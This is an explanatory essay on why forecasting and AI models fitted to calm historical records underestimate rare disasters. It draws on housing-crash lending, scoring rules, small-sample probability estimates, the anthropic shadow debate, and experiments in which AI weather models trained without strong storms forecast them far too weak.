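# Why AI systems trained on calm periods underestimate tail risks

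## What does it mean for a model to underestimate tail risk?

Tail risk is the chance and size of rare, very large losses at the far end of the range of outcomes. Banks, insurers and weather services estimate it with models that learn from historical records, and AI systems now do much of the same work. These records often contain no disaster of the kind being estimated. A model that learns from such a calm record can underestimate the danger, and the error may go unnoticed until a disaster happens.

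A mortgage lender in 2005 might have fitted a model of loan losses to the previous thirty years of American data. House prices had fallen in some cities in those years, but the national average had not fallen over any full year. That July, Ben Bernanke, soon to head the Federal Reserve, told a television interviewer, "We've never had a decline in house prices on a nationwide basis" (quoted in CEPR's *Federal Reserve Board Chairman Ben Bernanke's Greatest Hits*). The decline began soon afterwards. One index from the mortgage company Freddie Mac fell 0.8% over the year to March 2008, its first annual drop in 39 years, according to National Mortgage Professional's *National home values fall in Q1 of 2008*. FHFA's *Record Home Price Declines in Fourth Quarter* reports that by the end of 2008 the housing regulator's broadest index was down 4.5% on the year, the largest four-quarter drop in a series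 going back to 1975.

The lender's data contained no example of a national fall from which to judge how likely one was or how many borrowers across the country would stop paying if one came.

### Probability and size

To underestimate a disaster is to give it too low a probability, too small a size, or both. The two errors are separate, and a standard identity shows how they combine. Let L be the loss, t a high threshold and x some further amount:

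P(L > t + x) = P(L > t) × P(L > t + x, given that L > t)

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) calls the first factor occurrence and the second severity. Suppose the lender has a 2% chance each year of losing more than $100 million, and half of those losses exceed $300 million. The chance of a loss above $300 million is then 1% a year. One model might get the 2% right but predict that only one in twenty of those losses exceeds $300 million. Another might get the one-half right but put the chance of losing more than $100 million at 0.2%. Both models would put the chance of a loss above $300 million at 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure, but the first needs its severity estimate corrected and the second its occurrence estimate.

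Some common risk measures ignore how large the extreme losses are. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days, such as 1%. If two portfolios each lose more than $10 million on 1% of days, their value at risk is the same, even if one loses $11 million on those days and the other $500 million. In *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, listed the failure to capture tail risk among the measure's weaknesses. It proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall, which is the average of the losses that exceed value at risk.

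### Calibration, and why rare events defeat it

The usual test of a probability forecast is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, an examiner groups the forecasts by the probability they stated and counts. The figures here are invented:

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events expected | Events observed |
|---|---|---|---|
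| 50% | 200 | 100 | 97 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 104 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 53 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 0 |

The top three rows are good evidence of calibration, but the bottom row is very weak evidence. If the 1% forecasts are exactly right and the events are independent, a hundred forecasts yield one event on average, and none 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). There would also be no events about 90% of the time if the true chance were 0.1%, and about 5% of the time if it were 3%. For a yearly event, a hundred forecasts take a century. A lender with a million loans has hardly any more evidence about the risk of a crash, because all the loans are in the same national housing market and a crash hits them together.

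Scoring a model on common and rare cases together can completely hide its failure on the rare ones. In *A Primer on Tail Calibration*, Hannaoui imagines two forecasters predicting mortgage default rates over 24 months that include the four worst months of a crisis. Each forecaster gives a range for every month, and an examiner counts how often the outcome falls inside it. The forecaster who misses the crisis months scores 83% and the other scores 80%, so an examiner relying on this count would hire the wrong forecaster.

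### What an average score can see

Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, which are formulas that grade a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Three are common in research on tail risk, and a lower score is better on all of them.

- The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event.
- The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened.
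- The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades a forecast of a quantity such as rainfall. For every possible threshold the forecast implies a probability that the outcome will stay at or below it. The CRPS takes the Brier score at each threshold and adds them all up: CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, where F is the forecast distribution, y the outcome and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

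All three are proper, which *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) defines to mean that a forecaster who states an honest belief can expect a penalty no higher than any other statement would bring. Propriety doesn't determine how much lower the expected penalty is, and for rare events the difference can be tiny.

Let the true chance of a disaster be 1%, and compare an honest forecast of 1% with a forecast of 0.1%.

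| Penalty | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, disaster happens | 0.9801 | 0.9980 |
| Brier, no disaster | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier, expected | 0.009900 | 0.009981 |
| Logarithmic, disaster happens | 4.605 | 6.908 |
| Logarithmic, no disaster | 0.0101 | 0.0010 |
| Logarithmic, expected | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The tenfold error raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.000081, the square of the 0.009 gap between the two forecasts. This is an increase of less than 1%, because even the honest forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.0099. (As *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out, perfect predictions of uncertain events do not score zero.) The expected logarithmic penalty rises by about 0.014, a quarter of the honest forecaster's 0.056, so in theory the logarithmic score is much more sensitive to the error.

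Both margins are small compared with the variation due to chance. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for how widely the difference between two forecasts' scores varies from case to case. In this example, the formula implies that the average difference reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 1,100 forecasts under the logarithmic score and 2,000 under the Brier score. In a record with no disasters, the underestimate scores better every time under either rule, and a forecast of zero would score best.

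The choice of score still matters. Serafini and colleagues note that, because the Brier score measures absolute distance, it rates a forecast of zero above any forecast more than twice the true probability. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, finds this unacceptable. For an event that happens one time in a thousand, the Brier score ranks "never" above "one in 400", and Jewson wants meteorologists to replace it with a score based on the likelihood, which is the logarithmic score in another form. Jewson concedes that the objection rests on intuition, and a user for whom an error of 0.15 percentage points is harmless may reasonably disagree. The objection has force for catastrophic losses, where the difference between "never" and "one in 400" can decide whether anyone prepares.

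Under the logarithmic score, a single event that the forecast had called impossible brings an infinite penalty, so engineers sometimes cap the penalty. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study that trains language models to forecast events by rewarding good scores, examines a cap that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, and proves that the capped score is no longer proper. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 0.05%. Forecasts of 0.05% and zero receive the same capped penalty if it happens, but the forecast of zero receives a slightly smaller penalty if it doesn't. Training on the capped score therefore favors reporting that the disaster cannot happen.

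### Checking the tail by itself

Forecasts of whole distributions are hard to check in the tail, and not only because data is scarce. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail behaviour can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Hannaoui sketches the intuition for the CRPS. If a forecast matches the truth up to a very high threshold and is wrong only beyond it, raising the threshold shrinks the average penalty towards zero, while the far tail stays wrong. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) reports that using several scoring rules at once does not help either, and proposes ranking forecasts on rescaled values of the largest observations instead.

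Testing a model only on disasters doesn't work either, because it can reward a forecaster who predicts disaster every time. Lerch and colleagues simulated a perfect forecaster and an "extremist" who always predicted 2.5 units too high. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist's error was smaller (1.61 against 2.12).

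Tail calibration avoids that problem by comparing extreme outcomes with their forecast probabilities across all cases, including quiet ones. Allen and colleagues' version checks the two parts of tail risk, occurrence and severity, separately. To check occurrence, the examiner divides the number of times the outcome passed a high threshold by the sum of the forecast probabilities that it would. If the probabilities add up to ten and the outcome passed the threshold twenty-five times, the ratio is 2.5, and the forecast probabilities were too low. To check severity, the examiner looks only at the cases above the threshold and compares the sizes of the outcomes with the forecast distribution. If far more than a tenth of them fall in the forecasts' worst tenth, the forecast sizes were too small.

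*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* compares two statistical corrections of the same weather model, using 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. One assumes that rainfall follows a logistic distribution, whose tail thins out quickly; the other uses a generalized extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better, and a forecaster using the ordinary tools would have trusted it. Yet its tail was too light, and it failed badly on heavy rain. The heavier-tailed version did much better there, though it did not pass every formal test. Both versions learned from the same twenty years of past forecasts, so the difference between them comes from the choice of distribution, not from missing data.

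Tail calibration can be measured only if the data include some extreme outcomes. A data set of that size has plenty of days with more than 15 mm of rain, but the lender's data in 2005 included no nationwide housing crash.

### Beyond the record

A case is out-of-distribution if it is unlike anything in the training data. A 20% national fall in house prices would have been out-of-distribution for the lender, whose model could only extrapolate, that is, predict beyond the range of values in its training data. A regime change is a break after which the old pattern in a series no longer holds. For example, if lenders stop asking borrowers for proof of income, the same fall in prices may cause twice as many defaults as before, and each new loan may still look ordinary on the measures the model uses. Out-of-distribution cases and regime changes often occur together. Haldane (2009), in the speech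 *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, given as the Bank of England's director for financial stability, observed that asset prices that move separately in normal times move together under stress, so estimates of a bank's risk made before a crisis are too low.

Haldane also estimated how much a calm record can understate risk. British banks had to simulate a shock of the kind expected once in 25 years. In the 25 years before 2007, the worst result for economic growth was a fall of 1.4%, but the average worst result for 25-year periods over the long historical record was a fall of 3.8%. Haldane then priced insurance against falls in British share prices using only the years from 1998 to 2007. Compared with the long-run record, cover against any fall was about 45% too cheap, and cover that paid only after share prices had halved was nearly 90% too cheap, so the error was larger for more extreme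 falls. Haldane described these figures as illustrations, and they assume that the older centuries are a fair guide to the present.

The claim under test is that a model fitted to a calm record gives a crisis too low a probability, too small a size, or both, because the record lacks the data needed for a better estimate. Other causes can produce the same underestimate. People may change their behaviour after the record ends, like the lenders who stop checking incomes. The people who run a model may prefer a low answer; Haldane recalled a banker explaining that staff had no incentive to run severe tests, since a shock that bad would cost them their bonuses anyway and the authorities would have to step in. The model may have the wrong form, like the logistic rainfall forecasts, and make poor use of the extremes in its data. Or a language model may be able to describe a danger on request but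 leave it out of a plan. Adding a crisis to the data should correct the estimate if missing data was the only cause, but much of the error should remain if the cause was bonuses or a badly chosen distribution.

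## Why does a record without a crisis give too low an estimate?

Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 2% in any year, and a lender who doesn't know this has a record of the last 30 years. If the years are independent, there is a 55% chance that the record contains no crisis (0.98^30 ≈ 0.545). The simplest estimate of the yearly chance is the share of recorded years with a crisis, which is zero for a calm record. Training a model on that record also pushes its estimate towards zero, because a forecast of zero gets the best score when no crisis happens.

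Statisticians have several ways of giving an event that has not happened yet a probability above zero. On the lender's record they disagree widely:

| Method | Formula for n calm years | Result for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0/n | 0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/(n + 1) | 1.6% |
| Laplace's rule | 1/(n + 2) | 3.1% |
| Exact 95% upper bound | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 9.5% |
| Rule of three, a shortcut to that bound | 3/n | 10% |

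Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, traces Laplace's rule to the eighteenth-century puzzle of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if it has risen every morning so far. Laplace added one imaginary case of every possible outcome to the data. For the lender, this adds one crisis year and one calm year, giving an estimate of one crisis in 32 years. The Jeffreys estimate adds half a year of each. Both are Bayesian estimates, which start from a prior (a distribution of belief about the crisis rate before any data arrive) and update it on the record. Laplace's prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%.

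The upper bound, unlike a best guess, is the crisis rate p at which a calm record of n periods would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995) recommended to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their operations.

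Thirty calm years are good evidence against a crisis rate far above 10% a year, but they hardly help distinguish between lower rates. The chance of such a record is 55% if the true rate is 2% and 94% if it is 0.2%, so seeing one raises the odds in favour of the lower rate by a factor of only 1.7. The Jeffreys and Laplace estimates differ because their priors differ, and Laplace's is too high here, dropping below 2% only after 49 calm years. The estimate from a calm record therefore depends mostly on the method and need not be too low.

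Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that both priors put half their weight on rates above 50%, which is absurd for most rare events. They recommend a prior based on what people already know. Their example is a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old rate. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior whose average is the old rate, 0.15%, and reach an estimate of 0.022%.

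That is a large drop on weak evidence, since even the old agent would cause no reactions in a group of 167 patients 78% of the time. The estimate falls so far because about two-thirds of the prior's weight lies on rates below one in a million. A lender with a similarly shaped prior would be far too reassured by 30 calm years, so background knowledge has to be sound about very low rates as well as about the average.

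Using the upper bound is not always the cautious choice, because a high estimate of one risk can make another look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When the rule of three's upper bound was used as the false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With the average rate from a prior based partly on medical advice, it was 5.3%.

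### Right on average, usually too low

There is an obvious objection to calling the observed frequency too low. Over all the records that a 2% risk could produce, it is right on average:

| Crises in 30 years | Chance of such a record | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 10% | 6.7% |
| 3 or more | 2% | 10% or more |

Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The many records that give an estimate of zero offset the fewer that give one much higher than 2%, so the objection is correct but incomplete.

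But lenders can't average over possible histories. Those in the same country share one history, so their errors don't cancel, and more often than not their estimates are all too low. Errors also average out only if people use their models equally after calm and after crisis. If lenders abandoned a model whenever a crisis occurred and trusted it again only after 30 calm years, every model they trusted would put the chance of a crisis at zero, even though the formula is unbiased. Real lenders are less extreme, but any tendency to build or trust models mainly after calm biases the estimates in use downward.

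Choosing among many risks has a similar effect. Imagine an insurer that covers a hundred independent risks, each with a true chance of 2% a year, and prices each by its own 30-year record. It would charge nothing for about 55 of them and an average of 4.4% of the insured sum for the rest. The total would be about right if customers bought all the policies, but they will prefer the free ones, so the insurer will collect too little to cover its expected claims.

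### How bad a crisis could be

The size of a crisis needs a separate estimate, which can be too low even when the record contains many losses. Suppose loss sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.5. The chance that a loss exceeds x is then x^(−1.5), and the average loss is 3. One loss in a hundred exceeds 100^(2/3), or about 21.5, so the largest of 100 losses is typically around that size. Losses above a level m contribute a share m^(−0.5) of the average, which is about 21.5% when m = 21.5. A lender whose model leaves out that share would estimate the average loss at 2.35 instead of 3.

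More data helps slowly. With 1,000 observations, the typical largest loss is 100, and losses above that still account for 10% of the average. Cutting that share to 1% takes a million observations. Under an exponential distribution with the same average but a much thinner tail, losses above the typical largest account for 5.6% of the average with 100 observations and 0.8% with 1,000. A loss that breaks the record exceeds it by 3 on average under the exponential, while under the Pareto it averages three times the old record.

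Quantities like the Pareto losses are fat-tailed, meaning their extreme values are common enough to dominate the average. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb argues that the average of a fat-tailed sample usually lies below the true average. He proposes estimating the exponent first and calculating the average from it. This is a form of extrapolation, as is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that fits distributions to the largest observations.

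The remedy is sensitive to the exponent. Lowering the exponent from 1.5 to 1.2 doubles the average loss to 6, while raising it to 2 reduces the average to 2, and the evidence for any of these exponents comes from the same few large losses. The Pareto form may also be wrong. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested 24 data sets that other researchers had thought followed power laws, the family that includes the Pareto distribution, and rejected the power law for some of them (*Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, 2009). A lender also cannot lose more than it has lent, so the real tail must end somewhere. These objections weaken any particular figure for the missing losses, but they don't justify treating the largest loss so far as the worst possible.

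### Models with only a few crises to learn from

Lenders rarely rely on frequency alone. They often use logistic regression, which turns explanatory variables such as household debt into a probability. With one variable x, the formula is P(crisis) = 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x)), and a computer chooses the coefficients β₀ and β₁ that make the observed record most likely. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warn that this method can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events. They were writing about wars, and one of their data sets has 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war.

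The same explanation applies to the lender. Suppose crises tend to happen when debt is high. Thousands of calm observations show quite precisely how high debt can go without a crisis, but a handful of crises cannot show how low it can be when one strikes, because the lowest value in a small sample is almost always above the lowest possible value. The model therefore sets the threshold for danger too high, and some dangerous levels of debt look safe.

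For a simple case, King and Zeng derive an approximate bias in β₀ of (π − 0.5)/(nπ(1 − π)), where π is the average event probability and n is the number of observations. When events are rare, this is close to −1/(2 × the number of events). With five events, the estimated odds are about 10% too low, and with fifty, about 1%. This supports Allison's (2012) argument in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that the problem is having few events, not that events are a small share of the data. In his examples, 20 events among 1,000 cases are a problem, but 2,000 among 100,000 are not.

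Treating the estimated coefficients as certain also makes the estimate too low. Suppose the best estimate of a crisis probability is 1%, but the odds could just as well be 2.7 times higher or 2.7 times lower. The probability is then either 2.7% or 0.4%, which averages to 1.5%. King and Zeng's method corrects for both this error and the bias in the coefficients. In simulations with 1,000 observations, 2.8% of them events, their method and the ordinary one differed by an average of 63% on how much a given change in a predictor multiplied the risk.

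*Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) shows that corrections for rare events can overshoot. An ordinary logistic regression's average prediction over its training data always equals the observed share of events. In the paper's example, there are six events among 105 people, a share of 5.7%. Firth's popular correction, which uses the Jeffreys prior, raises the average prediction to 6.4%, and King and Zeng's preferred method would raise it to about 7%. King and Zeng knew that their method was biased upwards but accepted this because its total error was smaller.

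The bias of logistic regression is a flaw in the method, but it is modest once a record contains a few dozen events. The method has a worse problem on a record with no crisis, because its average prediction equals the observed share of crises, which is zero. Firth's correction, applied to 30 calm years with no explanatory variables, gives 1.6%, the same as the Jeffreys estimate. More calm cases would add little. King and Zeng found that researchers can keep all the wars, discard nearly all the pairs of countries at peace and lose hardly any precision.

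### Kinds of crisis that have never happened

The methods so far assume that the lender knows which event to worry about, but a record may also lack whole kinds of event. Painsky cites a New Zealand health report on 58 new cancer cases among Māori women under 30. The cases included 37 of the 75 types of cancer in the study, but the other 38 were still possible. For one missing type chosen in advance, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5.2% of cases. A standard adjustment that covers all 75 types at once raises this limit to 12.6%. Painsky's own formula gives a limit of about 8.9% for every missing type, however many types exist.

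A different method estimates the combined probability of everything not yet seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it during their wartime work on the Enigma cipher, and Good published it in 1953. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a theoretical paper on why language models make false statements, defines the Good-Turing estimate as the fraction of observations that appear exactly once in the sample. This works because an observation removed at random is new to the remaining sample only if its kind appeared exactly once, so the share of such observations estimates how often the next observation will be of a kind not seen before.

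*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) applies the estimate to a language model that was asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Its answers fell into six groups, one with eight answers, two with two answers and three with one. The estimated chance that the next answer is new is therefore 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% that the paper assumes is the true value. But the estimate is imprecise in small samples. If one of the three single answers had instead matched the group of eight, the estimate would have fallen to 13%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the largest expected squared error at about 0.61/n, where n is the number of observations. For 30 observations, that means a typical error of up to 14 percentage points.

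Good-Turing estimation doesn't help the lender when the record is calm. If each year is an observation, "calm" appears 30 times and nothing appears exactly once, so the estimated probability of anything new is zero. The method needs a record with many different small shocks, some of which happened only once. Even then, it estimates only the probability of a new kind of shock, not its size.

### Luck, shortness and survival

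A record can be calm because it is short. If the true chance of a crisis is 2% a year, five years pass without one 90% of the time, so such a record is almost no evidence of safety. A long record can also be calm through luck. At the same rate, a century passes without a crisis 13% of the time, and nothing in the record shows whether the cause was luck or low risk. Older data can lengthen a short record if the world has not changed too much since.

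The third possibility is that some disasters remove the people or institutions that would have recorded them. A lender who estimates the risk of bank failure from the history of banks that are still open will find no failures. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) gives a similar example. A researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them had a fatal heart attack before 100. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher selected people who had survived. If the researcher had picked ten people at random when they were young and all had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence.

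### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that survival distorts humanity's record of its own past. People can only look back on a history that allowed people to exist, so the worst catastrophes cannot appear in it. Their simplest model has one period of the past, in which a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and humans survive an eruption with probability Q. Among histories with survivors, the share that contain an eruption is

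PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times that, and the ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record for events that would certainly kill everyone.

They apply the argument to hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, which could have ended the human line and whose frequency is estimated mainly from evidence on Earth. The argument matters less where there is evidence from beyond the Earth. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole from what they know about nearby stars, which does not depend on the Earth having survived.

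Thomas replies that the argument leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors do tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But the fact that they survived is itself evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel. A comparison of two possible eruption rates shows how, with a 10% chance of surviving an eruption:

| Probability of the evidence | If eruptions have a 50% chance | If eruptions have a 10% chance | Factor in favour of the lower rate |
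|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | 55% | 91% | 1.65 |
| No eruption, given that humans survive | 91% | 99% | 1.09 |
| Humans survive and there was no eruption | 50% | 90% | 1.80 |

Anyone who takes survival for granted will treat a history without eruptions as almost worthless evidence, with a factor of 1.09. Counting survival as evidence too restores the factor of 1.80, which an observer in no danger would use. Thomas imagines such an observer on Mars, who studies Earth's record and has the same facts as someone on Earth. Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ.

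The result also holds for longer histories. The probability of surviving n periods with k eruptions is proportional to P^k (1 − P)^(n−k) Q^k. Q^k does not depend on P, so the danger of each eruption does not affect the comparison between rates. Ćirković and colleagues' model for several periods contains the same product. With their uniform prior, the average estimate of P is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule with no correction for survival.

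Toby Crisford reached the same conclusion in a forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, and tested it with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who always keep their gun for the second round survive both rounds about half the time, compared with about once in a thousand for players who always switch. If surviving the first round were no evidence of which gun a player had picked, switching would not change the odds.

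Crisford found one way the shadow could remain. If there are enormously many inhabited planets, some will have calm histories whatever the eruption rate, so the existence of survivors somewhere is little evidence about that rate. People must also regard themselves as a random pick from only those observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history. Crisford considers that choice arbitrary, and it is hard even to define outside a toy model. Thomas's case also has a disputed step, about how people should reason from chances when the outcome affects how many people exist. Still, the cancellation is simple arithmetic, and avoiding it requires an unusual assumption.

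A calm record can still give too low an estimate. If every eruption were fatal, survivors would always observe a frequency of zero. Thomas agrees that zero would probably be too low, just as it would be for the chance of heads on a coin that had landed tails 1,000 times in a row. The rule of three is more useful because it gives an upper limit. Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years, so the upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is about 1 in 67,000. Dangers that humans have created have much shorter records, so their limits are higher. Eight decades without a nuclear war give a limit of about 4% a year.

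## What do neural networks predict beyond the extremes they were trained on?

Observed frequency, the rule of three and similar estimates use only the number of crises in a record. A neural network also learns from the rest of the record, so it might use mild events to predict how severe ones behave. A network that has learned how warm seas strengthen weak storms might forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data, and one trained on small falls in house prices might forecast the losses from a large fall.

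Weather forecasting offers the best test of this hope because the weather record contains extremes. Researchers can remove them, train a network on the remaining data, and compare its forecasts with the storms that occurred.

### Deleting the strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). FourCastNet takes a snapshot of the global atmosphere and predicts the next one, six hours later. Repeating this step extends the forecast to several days. Its training data cover 1979 to 2015 and come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model.

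The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues treated 988 hectopascals (hPa) as the rough boundary of a Category 3 storm in ERA5 and 970 hPa as that of a Category 5, the strongest class. They prepared five training sets:

| Training set | Snapshots removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
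| Random | A quarter, none with strong tropical storms | About the same as full |
| No strong storms | All with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter | Far too weak |
| No strong Pacific storms | Those with such pressures in the Western Pacific | Much better than with no strong storms |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Those with such pressures in the North Atlantic | Much better than with no strong storms |

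They trained five models on each set, starting from different random weights, for a total of 25 models. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different versions of the initial weather.

When the forecasts began a day before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms predicted that the storm would strengthen for about a day. The strengthening then slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecasts began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the starting snapshot already contained a stronger tropical storm than any in the models' training data. These models predicted that the storm would weaken back towards the range in that data.

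In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random versions had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then staying above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster using those models would have seen a plausible Category 3 storm and no sign that the forecast was wrong.

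The usual tests would not have exposed the problem, because the models trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, tropical weather, cyclone tracks and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms.

The design also rules out some other explanations for why the version trained without strong storms forecast them worse than the full version did. The smaller training set was not the cause, because the random version lost just as much data and forecast the strong storms about as well as the full one. Poor physics doesn't explain the gap either. In real cyclones, the wind and the pressure gradient keep a certain balance, and near the storm's centre the full version and the version without strong storms violated it about equally badly. That leaves the missing storms as the cause of the gap. They don't explain the whole error, because even the full version made the storms somewhat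 too weak.

The experiment covers only one model and one kind of event. Training a single copy took about a week on four processors, and newer models need far more computation. An older result supports the same conclusion. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 test on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a toy model of chaos. A network trained on the system's full range of behaviour reproduced it almost perfectly, but when the researchers left part of that range out of the training data, the network did very poorly on that part.

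### Learning from storms elsewhere

The models trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better there than the models trained without strong storms from any ocean. They predicted that every test storm in that ocean would strengthen, and that many would fall well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the full version. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

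Storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although the training data still contained plenty of them with pressures below 988 hPa. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from water vapour condensing over warm seas, and its winds rise steeply as its central pressure falls. A storm outside the tropics gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and its low pressure often comes with weak winds. Learning how pressure and wind are related in these storms therefore teaches a network little about tropical cyclones. Whether an event lies inside the training range depends on how its variables move together, so checking each variable separately can miss that an event lies outside it.

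The same distinction explains an apparent success for extrapolation. On 16 April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain in 24 hours, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km wide box around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead.

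*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether GraphCast extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker storms or drew on similar storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. They trained GraphCast further on data altered so that no storm of the same type outside Dubai brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. They left Dubai's own data unchanged, so a model that extrapolated from that data should have kept its forecast. Instead, the rainfall forecast fell to just above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

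This is good evidence for translocation. Its one weakness is that capping the rainfall trains the network to predict little rain from powerful storms, which deleting the storms would not have done. Still, the result fits the cyclone experiment, which avoided that problem by training from scratch.

GraphCast's errors on heavy rain come partly from smoothing, not just from missing data. For five storms between 2020 and 2023 that each brought at least 90 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at between 30 and 60 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Networks learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail. Training on squared error also favours blurred forecasts, because it penalises a sharp peak in slightly the wrong place twice, once where the rain fell and once where it didn't. FuXi, a Chinese model trained on the same period, forecast about 25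 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The training data were the same for both forecasts, so Sun and colleagues attribute most of the five-day shortfall to smoothing.

### Straight lines and constants

Theory gives one reason why a network's predictions might level off or fall outside its training range. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces joined at kinks. Along any straight line away from the data, the function eventually passes its last kink, and from there the output changes at a constant rate, which can be zero or negative. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved this for a simplified form of training and found in experiments that networks' outputs become linear soon after the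 inputs leave the training data.

A network trained to square numbers between −1 and 1 might continue in a straight line beyond that range. The curve's slope at 1 is 2, so the network would predict 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 for 3, when the correct answer is 9. If a lender's losses grow faster than house prices fall, for instance because many borrowers stop paying once they owe more than their house is worth, a straight line will also underestimate the losses in a crash. If losses levelled off instead, it would overestimate them, so linear extrapolation doesn't consistently err on the side of caution. Xu and colleagues also found that networks extrapolate well when their designers build the right non-linear step into the architecture.

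Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) describe a different tendency in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested image and text models on inputs increasingly unlike the training data and found that the outputs often moved towards a constant close to the best answer a model could give without using the input. For a model trained on squared error, that answer is the average outcome in the training data; for one trained on the logarithmic score, it is the share of training cases in each category.

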